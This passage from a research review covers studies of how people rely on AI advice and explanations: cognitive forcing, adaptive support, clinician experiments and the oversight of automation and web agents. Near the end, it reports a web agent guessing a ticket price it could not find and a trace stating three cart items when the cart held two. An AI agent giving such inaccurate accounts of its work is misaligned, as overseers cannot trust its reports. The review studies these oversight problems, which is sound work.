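Cognitive forcing more than tripled error recovery, but people without AI did far better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also followed correct advice less often. The joint accuracy formula implies that, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% with cognitive forcing. The differences between the button, the wait and answering first were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish which works best.

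People found the system more complex when it used cognitive forcing. Across all the designs, the people who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose an interface based on its officers' preferences might therefore choose the one that helped them catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefits went mainly to people who already had an advantage. People with high need for cognition did better in general, finding the right ingredient 67% of the time against 44% for the others. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing also helped them more, and warn that it could widen the gap between the groups. Their results are less clear than that:

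| When the AI was wrong | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. On the stricter measure, the gain was significant only for people with high need for cognition. Their gain was about 6 points larger than the other group's, but the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 4 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. People with high need for cognition also trusted and liked cognitive forcing less than getting the advice immediately, while the other group's ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

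### Answering first while the AI fails

If answering before seeing an AI's answer reliably protects people from wrong advice, it should be especially useful when the AI malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 48 people who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

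The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. It was then right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also did not match the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = .037), but judging from the published averages, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance (p is about .09). There is therefore stronger evidence that answering first gave no protection than that it did harm.

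These people could still classify the sounds on their own. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but their confidence fell. They seem to have doubted themselves when the AI kept disagreeing with them. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

The difference from the meal experiment may come from the task. A person can look at a plate and see that the AI has overlooked the rice, but even a trained listener may be unsure about a faint heart murmur. Someone who answers first but cannot confirm the answer has little basis for keeping it when a supposedly 96% accurate system disagrees. The people who saw the AI's answer first still had to listen to the recording, so they may have done much of the same thinking as those who answered first.

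Schlicker and colleagues gave participants no explanations of the AI's answers, so they did not test whether answering first helps people use an explanation. They also always made the AI worse over time, but real failures may be more gradual or come and go. Even so, a hospital could not safely rely on its doctors to notice such a failure. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients, where a sudden change would be easier to see. They add that regularly answering first may help doctors keep their skills, even if it does not improve the immediate decision.

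Mixed results are common in this field. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of appropriate reliance and counted seven in which interventions had positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect.

### Explanations on request and in part

A button that opens an explanation gives people the control that many ask for and keeps the screen short for everyone else, but it only works if people press it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose the better of two exercise plans for fictional people. When advice was available on request, participants with high need for cognition opened it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for those with low need for cognition.

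In that experiment, the button hid both the AI's recommendation and its explanation. People who ignored it decided alone, which was an advantage whenever the AI was wrong. Many oversight systems show the recommendation automatically and hide only the explanation. When the AI is wrong, a loan officer who ignores the button in such a system still sees "reject", but not the missed payments that would reveal the mistake. On-request explanations may therefore work better if the system hides the recommendation too.

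Some systems give an explanation without a recommendation. In the exercise task, the AI might show the comment "pilates supports flexibility goals" and leave the choice to the person, which should encourage people to work out the answer themselves. In a test with 964 people, those with low need for cognition learned more from such comments than from recommendations with explanations, as measured by later questions without AI. But they also overrelied more on the AI during the task (p = .04 for both results).

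This is not surprising, because people can overrely on an AI even when they think carefully. When the AI was wrong, its comment was true but irrelevant, such as praising running for its intensity when the person wanted flexibility. People who thought about the comment could learn a fact about running and still choose the wrong plan. Similarly, a loan officer who reads only "two missed payments" may think carefully about what they mean for the loan without checking whose payments they are.

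Staged explanations carry a similar risk if the first stage is convincing. They did not effectively reduce cognitive load in Anik and Bunt's experiment, and on-request explanations did not reduce overreliance in Cau and Spano's study of job applications.

### A system that learns when to help

An adaptive system could decide for each case whether to show a recommendation, an explanation, both or neither. Buçinca and colleagues built one for the exercise task with offline reinforcement learning, a method that finds a good strategy from records of past decisions instead of experimenting on current users. It works in five steps:

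1. **Collect examples.** In the records of 142 people, each person answered 33 questions, 24 of them with a randomly chosen type of support. The AI was right on 75% of these 24.
2. **Describe each situation.** The state has five parts: the person's need for cognition (high or low), the subject of the question (exercise intensity, goal, safety or medical condition), whether the AI is right, how well the person has done on that subject so far, and how well they did on three questions at the start. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states.
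3. **List the possible actions.** The system can give no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that opens both.
4. **Score each action.** The reward is r = (1 − λ)p + λd. Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, d measures whether they answer a later question on the same subject correctly without help, and λ sets the importance of learning.
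5. **Update a table of values and use it.** The table holds a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each recorded decision, the algorithm changes it by

 Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the size of the adjustment, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. After 200 passes through the data, the system chooses the action with the highest value in each state.

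To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers set both λ and γ to 0. The update then compares the current value, Q, only with whether the person answered correctly. For example, if Q is 0.60, α is 0.1 and the answer is right, Q rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. The values in the table come to approximate how often people answer correctly with each type of help in each state. To maximise learning instead, the researchers set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

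In a first test with 316 people, those who used the accuracy version made significantly more correct choices than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. People with high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. This is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In a second test with 964 people, the accuracy version again did better than fixed or random support. The researchers report complementary performance in that test for people with low need for cognition, who were right 77% of the time with an AI that was right 73% of the time.

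Learning was harder to improve. People with low need for cognition learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version in the first test, but not in the second. The records to learn from were also sparse, with about 3,400 supported decisions for 256 combinations of state and action, an average of roughly 13 each.

The gains in accuracy depended on including in the state whether the AI was right, which is information no real system would have. The accuracy version mostly used it to show right advice and withhold wrong advice. With only two exercise plans to choose between, a system with this information could have recommended the other plan whenever its first choice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic. Their tests therefore show only how much good timing could help in the best case.

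A real system would have to use its confidence instead, which can be wrong. In Cau and Spano's loan study, the AI had high confidence in two of its three mistakes, although the researchers had chosen the cases to include such mistakes. An adaptive system would have shown those two incorrect recommendations when it should have hidden them.

### Who asks and who is profiled

People who most need an explanation may be the least likely to ask for it. The low request rate among people with low need for cognition supports this, but only if they would have benefited from the advice they did not open. The heart-sound experiment suggests a more general reason. Most participants did not notice that the AI was failing, so they would have had no particular reason to ask why it gave an answer.

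A system could solve this by choosing when to show each officer an explanation, but it might need a lot of information about them. The exercise system used a personality score and a running record of each person's mistakes. In a workplace, an employer could use the same record to judge performance or decide whom to dismiss. Officers who feared this might answer the personality questionnaire dishonestly, which would make the system's choices worse.

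Profiling could also be unfair to applicants. If a bank shows the missed payments only to officers with certain scores, whether an applicant gets a fair hearing depends partly on the officer's personality. The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers usually divide people at the median of their own sample, so the same officer could count as high in one study and low in another. Cau and Spano warn that this makes results harder to reproduce. A bank that followed their finding on wrong, low-confidence advice would hide feature attributions from some officers on the basis of 133 decisions.

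Giving everyone the same interface can also be unfair if it mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. After the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people with low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forms of cognitive forcing. They also suggested using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would make it less tiresome for everyone.

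Choosing by case needs much less personal information. In the exercise system, the best strategies for immediate accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition (p = .10). Whether the AI was right mattered most. Without testing anyone's personality, a bank could ask every officer to open the credit file when the system's confidence is low or the name on the file does not match the application.

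## Studies with clinicians

Most people in the experiments described so far had no training in the task. They priced apartments or chose medicines for aliens, and their mistakes harmed no one. Doctors who oversee an AI system have years of practice and established habits of checking, and a wrong decision can harm a patient. Their experience and the higher stakes might help them recognize a poor explanation, or might leave them with less to gain from a good one. The effect can vary even among clinicians doing the same task, since some of those who estimated fetal age did worse with explanations than without them.

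### Drug doses in intensive care

Intensive care doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They often disagree about how much of each to give. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) used this uncertainty to measure how much AI advice changes a prescription. The study showed 86 of these doctors, 31 of them senior, the records of 16 patients and asked them what dose of fluid and of vasopressor they would give over the next hour.

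The first four patients were for practice. For the other 12, doctors saw the patient's record either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the doses recommended by a system called AI Clinician, or AI Clinician's recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses the doctors chose.

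| Added to the patient's record | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = .872) | 0.04 (p = .201) | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 (p = .002) | 0.05 (p = .010) | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 (p = .007) | 0.05 (p = .002) | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation had no detectable further effect. The reported shifts exaggerate the advice's influence, because the researchers counted changes in either direction as positive. Even without any advice, two groups of doctors treating the same patient would differ a little by chance, and this method would count that difference as a shift.

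The explanation was also weak. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This could show a doctor why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should get that dose, so the doctor could not use it to verify the advice. Several doctors also commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

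Doctors gave the explanations an average of about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers can judge explanations by asking clinicians about them. But a doctor might find an explanation useful because it exposed poor advice, and would then follow that advice less. Ratings could therefore still predict good decisions, even though they did not predict agreement with the advice.

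This experiment can show that advice influenced doctors, but not whether it improved their decisions, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. Prescriptions varied more from one doctor to the next when the added information pointed to a higher dose than doctors would normally give, and less when it pointed to a lower dose. Giving doctors this information therefore might not make treatment more consistent.

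### Wrong findings on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest X-rays each. All the participants had learned to read X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. These decisions could be scored because the diagnoses were known. The AI was right 70% of the time.

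Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in varying order. The researchers told them that a different AI analyzed each set, although the same model made all the predictions. The model had learned to write explanations from sentences in real radiology reports, so its text sounded much like a colleague's notes on the location, size and likely meaning of a shadow.

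Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were right 7.3 percentage points less often than people with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less often than people with only a heatmap. Across all images, this group agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This resembles the persuasion found among members of the public.

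Kayser and colleagues call the effect of text severe overreliance, but these comparisons are with heatmaps. The clearest evidence that text was worse than no explanation comes from images where the AI's finding was wrong but specialists had rated the explanation as fairly accurate. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the lung that the AI wrongly calls pneumonia. On such images, people given text agreed with the AI 10.1% more often than people given no explanation.

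Three radiologists had scored every explanation for how much correct information it contained, and the researchers split the explanations at the midpoint. This gives four combinations:

| | AI's finding is wrong | AI's finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation largely incorrect | Can reveal the mistake | Can confuse the doctor |
| Explanation largely correct | Can mislead the doctor | Can convince the doctor |

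Explanations tended to help in the top left and bottom right cells and to do harm in the other two. In the cells where they helped, people who saw text and a heatmap together were right 6.3 points more often than people without explanations. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but several other results did not. In the other two cells, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps and by 3.9 with the combination, though the second drop was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

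A hospital cannot tell in advance when an explanation will help, because it would need to know which of the AI's findings are wrong. But it can choose a form of explanation whose mistakes are easy to see. When participants correctly rejected the AI's finding, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful. A bright patch outside the lungs is an obvious sign that something is wrong. Inaccurate written explanations did not have this effect, perhaps because text can be fluent even when it describes the wrong thing.

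The participants' preferences were the opposite of these results. They ranked text alone highest on average and heatmaps alone lowest, and they guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. They also took the longest when shown both text and heatmaps, at 43 seconds per image compared with 36 with no explanation, and the difference would add up over a long list of patients.

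### Written explanations from language models

The format of a written explanation may matter as much as having one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, doctors did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step, which also led them to rely on it more appropriately. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors routinely draw up.

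This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should remind doctors that the first answer may be wrong. Perhaps the familiar clinical format made the answer look like the result of a careful comparison. A chain of steps gives doctors more claims to check against the image, and one false step may be enough to raise suspicion.

In dermatology, clinicians seem to have performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. The finding comes from an August 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, as reported in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Explanations that appeared before people had formed their own view increased reliance on the AI. Digital Health Insights, in what appears to be an account of the same work, adds that the difference in physicians' accuracy was not statistically significant. With explanations,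 however, their confidence matched their correctness better. That could matter even if accuracy stays the same, because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order a biopsy or ask a colleague.

HospiMedica says the findings support interfaces that make users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. But in the heart-sound experiment, doctors who answered first were no better protected when the AI began to fail. Medical training in general also offers little protection. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem.

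### Right advice that doctors reject

Doctors can also do harm by ignoring an AI that is right. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, tested this with 125 participants from ten countries. Each participant checked the same 50 head scans for bleeding inside the skull in three sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees, and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

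Rejecting right advice (underreliance) lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice did, partly because right advice was four times as common. Suppose a doctor reads 50 scans with an AI that is right on 40 of them. If the doctor rejects 15% of the right advice and accepts half of the wrong advice, the rejections cause six mistakes and the acceptances cause five, even though the doctor handles right advice far better than wrong advice.

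Annotations made doctors less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a doctor who would get 80% of such scans right alone would get about 88% right with the advice.

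This figure combines the effect of the annotation with the effect of being given a right answer. It also leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong, and Yesil gives no equivalent figure for those, so the annotations could also have led doctors to accept wrong advice more often. In this task, though, an annotation is fairly easy to check, because it directs the doctor to one place in a large set of images, where a small bleed may be visible to anyone who looks. The drawn paths in the maze experiments worked much the same way.

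Doctors were an average of 1.8 seconds faster per scan with annotated advice than alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .071). They were also especially likely to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is when a second opinion should be most valuable.

*Calibrating Reliance* supports the finding about rejected advice with simulations involving more than 300 medical professionals. Participants worked in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy, and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring the AI was more common and more harmful than following it wrongly.

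The chest X-ray experiment seems to show the opposite problem, but differences between the studies could explain this. Its participants saw the AI's finding before giving any answer of their own, while those in *Calibrating Reliance* had already answered and may have been reluctant to change their minds. The X-ray experiment also included no specialist radiologists, who have more reason to trust their own reading and less to gain from help. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), which reports an earlier X-ray experiment, also found a benefit for doctors outside the specialty. In the brain-scan trial, it was mainly the less experienced participants who rated annotated advice as more useful than a bare prediction.

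Whether a hospital should worry more about missed bleeds or false alarms therefore depends on who reads the scans, how accurate the AI is, and the consequences of each error. A missed bleed can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually leads to a second look.

### Detail, format and effort

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* comes closer to a direct test of information overload than the experiments with members of the public. Its 28 participants worked in breast cancer care in the United States, and about 60% were radiologists. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. There were ten images at each stage, and the AI provided more information each time:

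1. its diagnosis;
2. the probability of each possible diagnosis;
3. the suspected location of the tumour;
4. the location, with areas of high and low confidence marked.

After each stage, participants rated their mental demand and stress on five-point scales. The changes are relative to the first stage, when the AI gave only a diagnosis:

| Information from the AI | Change in mental demand | Change in stress |
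|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Also the tumour's location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Also areas of high and low confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

Only the rise in stress when the AI first marked the tumour's location was statistically significant (p = .015). Stress then fell at the most detailed stage, so it did not simply increase with the amount of information. According to the paper's discussion, the most detailed stage increased mental demand, but the published estimate for that stage is slightly below the estimate for the first stage. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could have made later stages feel easier and hidden some of the load from the extra detail.

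The paper does not report how accurate participants were at each stage, so it cannot show whether more detail led to better or worse diagnoses. It does report accuracy by the AI's confidence, and concludes that high confidence led to overreliance. It reports that performance was 0.015 lower when the AI was highly confident, a significant difference (p = .020), and 0.087 lower when its confidence was low, which was not significant (p = .675). An effect almost six times as large should not normally be so much less certain in a comparison like this one. The paper may have swapped the two p-values. If so, people did worse when the AI was unsure, which would be unsurprising because those images were probably harder.

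Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the format of explanations rather than the amount in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions in 40 simulated patients, choosing among three diagnoses for each patient. They had up to 90 seconds with the patient's file before they saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or a text with important passages highlighted. The AI made more mistakes in half of the cases than in the other half.

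The published accuracy rates make it possible to work out how many mistakes the doctors made with each format:

| Format | Wrong diagnoses (of 220) | Time per case | Workload score | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 93 seconds | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 10 | 106 seconds | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 7 | 88 seconds | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 8 | 92 seconds | 7.92 | 4.17 |

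Time, workload and trust differed significantly between formats, but accuracy did not. With only 31 mistakes in 880 diagnoses, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in accuracy. The doctors were right 95.5% of the time when the AI was less reliable and 97.5% when it was more reliable, so most of them could evidently diagnose these cases correctly regardless of the AI's advice. Every doctor received some explanation, so the experiment could not test whether any format was better than none.

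With the more reliable AI, doctors were fastest when using decision trees, at 79 seconds per case. With the less reliable one, decision trees took them 107 seconds, while tables went up only from 85 to 91. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking doubtful advice. If so, a format that is faster with a reliable AI may lose this advantage when the AI starts making mistakes, and a hospital that timed its doctors only while the AI performed well would underestimate how long they need.

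No format was best on every measure. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, although the researchers had predicted they would trust it least. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred it, partly because it was familiar from other chatbots. But they found decision trees less demanding and tables slightly faster.

### What intensive care staff ask for

An experiment can show that an explanation changed decisions, because the researchers control who receives it. But they also choose the cases, the time available and the AI's task, and they may leave out the factors that make explanations useful or useless on a ward. Interviews can reveal these missing factors, but they cannot measure how much each one matters.

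For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a system that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Six of the 14 said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or decision is. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, unlike telling pneumonia apart from another lung disease.

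Two participants tied the need for explanations to experience. A senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". This is plausible, and the X-ray and brain-scan results partly support it. In the sepsis experiment, however, years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely doctors followed the AI. Junior staff may want explanations more than senior staff do but use them no better, and they may be less able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

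The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same correct warning, produced by different methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm at the top of its list, and the second method did not list it. The clinicians were largely unconcerned by this contradiction, although it would worry most software developers. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the explanation against everything else they know.

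This makes sense for an alert, because the nurse's next step is to go to the bedside, where better evidence is available, whether the system attributes the alert to blood pressure or breathing. Six participants accordingly cared more about accurate predictions than about accurate explanations. A doctor diagnosing from a scan has no bedside examination that would settle the question as quickly, and may depend more on the explanation. Even for alerts, three participants thought that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough to make him or her less certain.

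Participants wanted short explanations that also covered a lot. Seven asked for simple, concise explanations that they could choose to open. Nine wanted the system to take account of information such as the patient's history and other illnesses, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased. A senior nurse pointed out that staff already know a long stay raises the risk of complications, so naming it as a factor adds little, but a trend in breathing or blood pressure might be useful. Guo and colleagues' theory likewise implies that an explanation can help only if it supplies something the reader has missed.

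Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a system is new and matter less as clinicians see how well it performs. This is a forecast, because none of the 14 participants had used AI decision support tools. Eleven had used tools that did not run on AI, and the other three had worked only with paper charts. In addition, every warning in the scenarios was correct, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm.

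### AI tools in daily use

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a field study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools in their work to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left radiologists in all three departments more uncertain.

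Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer took the AI's results into account regularly in their final decisions. They questioned each result and related it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not use the AI's results in their decisions. All three departments had installed the software, so counting installations would have overstated how many were using it.

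These observations fit the experiments in which doctors rejected right advice, and suggest why they did. Without an explanation, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to work out what in the image might have led to its result, and many will not spend the time and effort. An explanation could reduce that effort. But the departments differed in their tools, images and routines, so the fieldwork cannot isolate the effect of missing explanations. It also did not measure whether the lung radiologists' decisions became more accurate.

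Surveys can reach many more users than an observer can follow. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed radiologists about a tool that looks for brain bleeds on scans they read remotely. Such a survey shows how users see a tool in practice, but it cannot replace a count of the errors they catch, especially since the doctors who read chest X-rays misjudged which AI was more accurate.

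*The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in its emergency department in 2018. The project team sought clinicians' trust without relying on explanations of individual predictions. It defined the problem together with clinicians, built relationships with the people who would use the system, left treatment decisions to the doctors, and kept asking for feedback after the launch.

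The Australian clinicians would probably approve of relying on testing, since 11 of the 14 said that their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance and patient outcomes. The doctors in the sepsis experiment considered randomised trials more important than observational studies for deciding whether to use an AI system. Another reason to rely on testing is that doctors in emergency care may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's guidance also notes.

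Duke did not compare Sepsis Watch with a version that explained its scores, so explanations might still have improved decisions about individual patients. Emergency doctors also had help from specialist nurses, who monitored the system, reviewed the records of patients it flagged, and telephoned the doctor in charge. The doctor could ask the nurse why a patient looked ill, which the system's score did not explain.

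## Supervising automation and AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an agent that searches for the applicant's credit file, reads it, calculates the debt ratio, looks up the employer and drafts a decision. Its trace of these steps might be several pages long. If the search returned two people with similar names and the agent opened the wrong file, the mistake would appear in one line near the top, and every later step would follow correctly from it.

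Checking every line of the trace against its source may take a loan officer longer than processing the application by hand, but an officer who reads only the draft decision can't notice the mix-up. Most research on overseeing such systems looks for a way to review more than the decision but less than the full trace.

### Operators in simulators

People who supervise aircraft and industrial plants have faced a version of this problem for decades. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) return to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less situation awareness (knowledge of what is going on) they have. They are therefore least prepared in the rare cases that need them.

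In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should show its operator to maintain that awareness. They followed the engineer Mica Endsley, who had divided situation awareness into noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Their model has three matching levels, shown here with invented entries for the loan agent:

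| Level | What the operator learns | For the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and what it plans to do | Reading one of two credit files found under this name |
| 2 | Why it is doing this | Chose this file because its address is more recent |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Expects to reject; 70% sure that the file is the applicant's |

Only the second level is strictly an explanation. The first is a status report and the third is a forecast, but in this example any of the three could lead the officer to ask about the other file.

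Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who planned missions for several unmanned vehicles. An agent proposed a plan and an alternative, and participants chose between them. Their choices improved as the display added levels, with no increase in workload or response time.

Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they studied complacency, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it. Participants guided a simulated convoy, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. People who saw the agent's reasons were less complacent than people who saw only its recommendations. A third group also saw how old the information behind each reason was, and they were more complacent than the group that saw the reasons without this detail. The extra item took little time to read, so the amount of information probably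 wasn't the cause. Wright and colleagues attributed the result to ambiguity. An operator who learns that a report of fog is an hour old can't tell whether it is still foggy, and accepting the recommendation is an easy way to avoid the question.

A systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 experiments of this kind. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, at least where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

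Explanations have a better record here than in most of the experiments on single decisions. One likely reason is that a simulator's designers know in advance which facts matter and can put a few of them on the map, where the operator is already looking. Designers can't do that for an agent that might be asked to do almost anything, and its trace is usually whatever text it produces as it works.

### Checking a web-using agent

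In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

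In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together, participants and the agent produced wrong results in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of whether an annual aquarium pass would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

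Nine of the 12 complained that the material was too long, too repetitive or too hard to connect to anything meaningful. Some had doubts but dismissed them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three ways to shorten the trace. Participants saw a finished task with one of the summaries, could still open the full trace, and judged whether the agent's answer was correct:

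| Summary | What it shows | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of what the task required, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

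People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it leaves out the details where errors occur. For the loan agent, it would show "find credit file, calculate debt ratio, draft decision", the same steps a careful agent would take. The specification focuses on the result instead, and would include a line such as "assumes that the file with the more recent address is the applicant's".

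However, each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks. People spent over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other summaries, and went back to the full trace more often. Several found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, which may have annoyed them enough to make them check.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and each requirement had a mark to show whether the agent had met it, had contradicted it, or had left the matter unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts:

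| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right results accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

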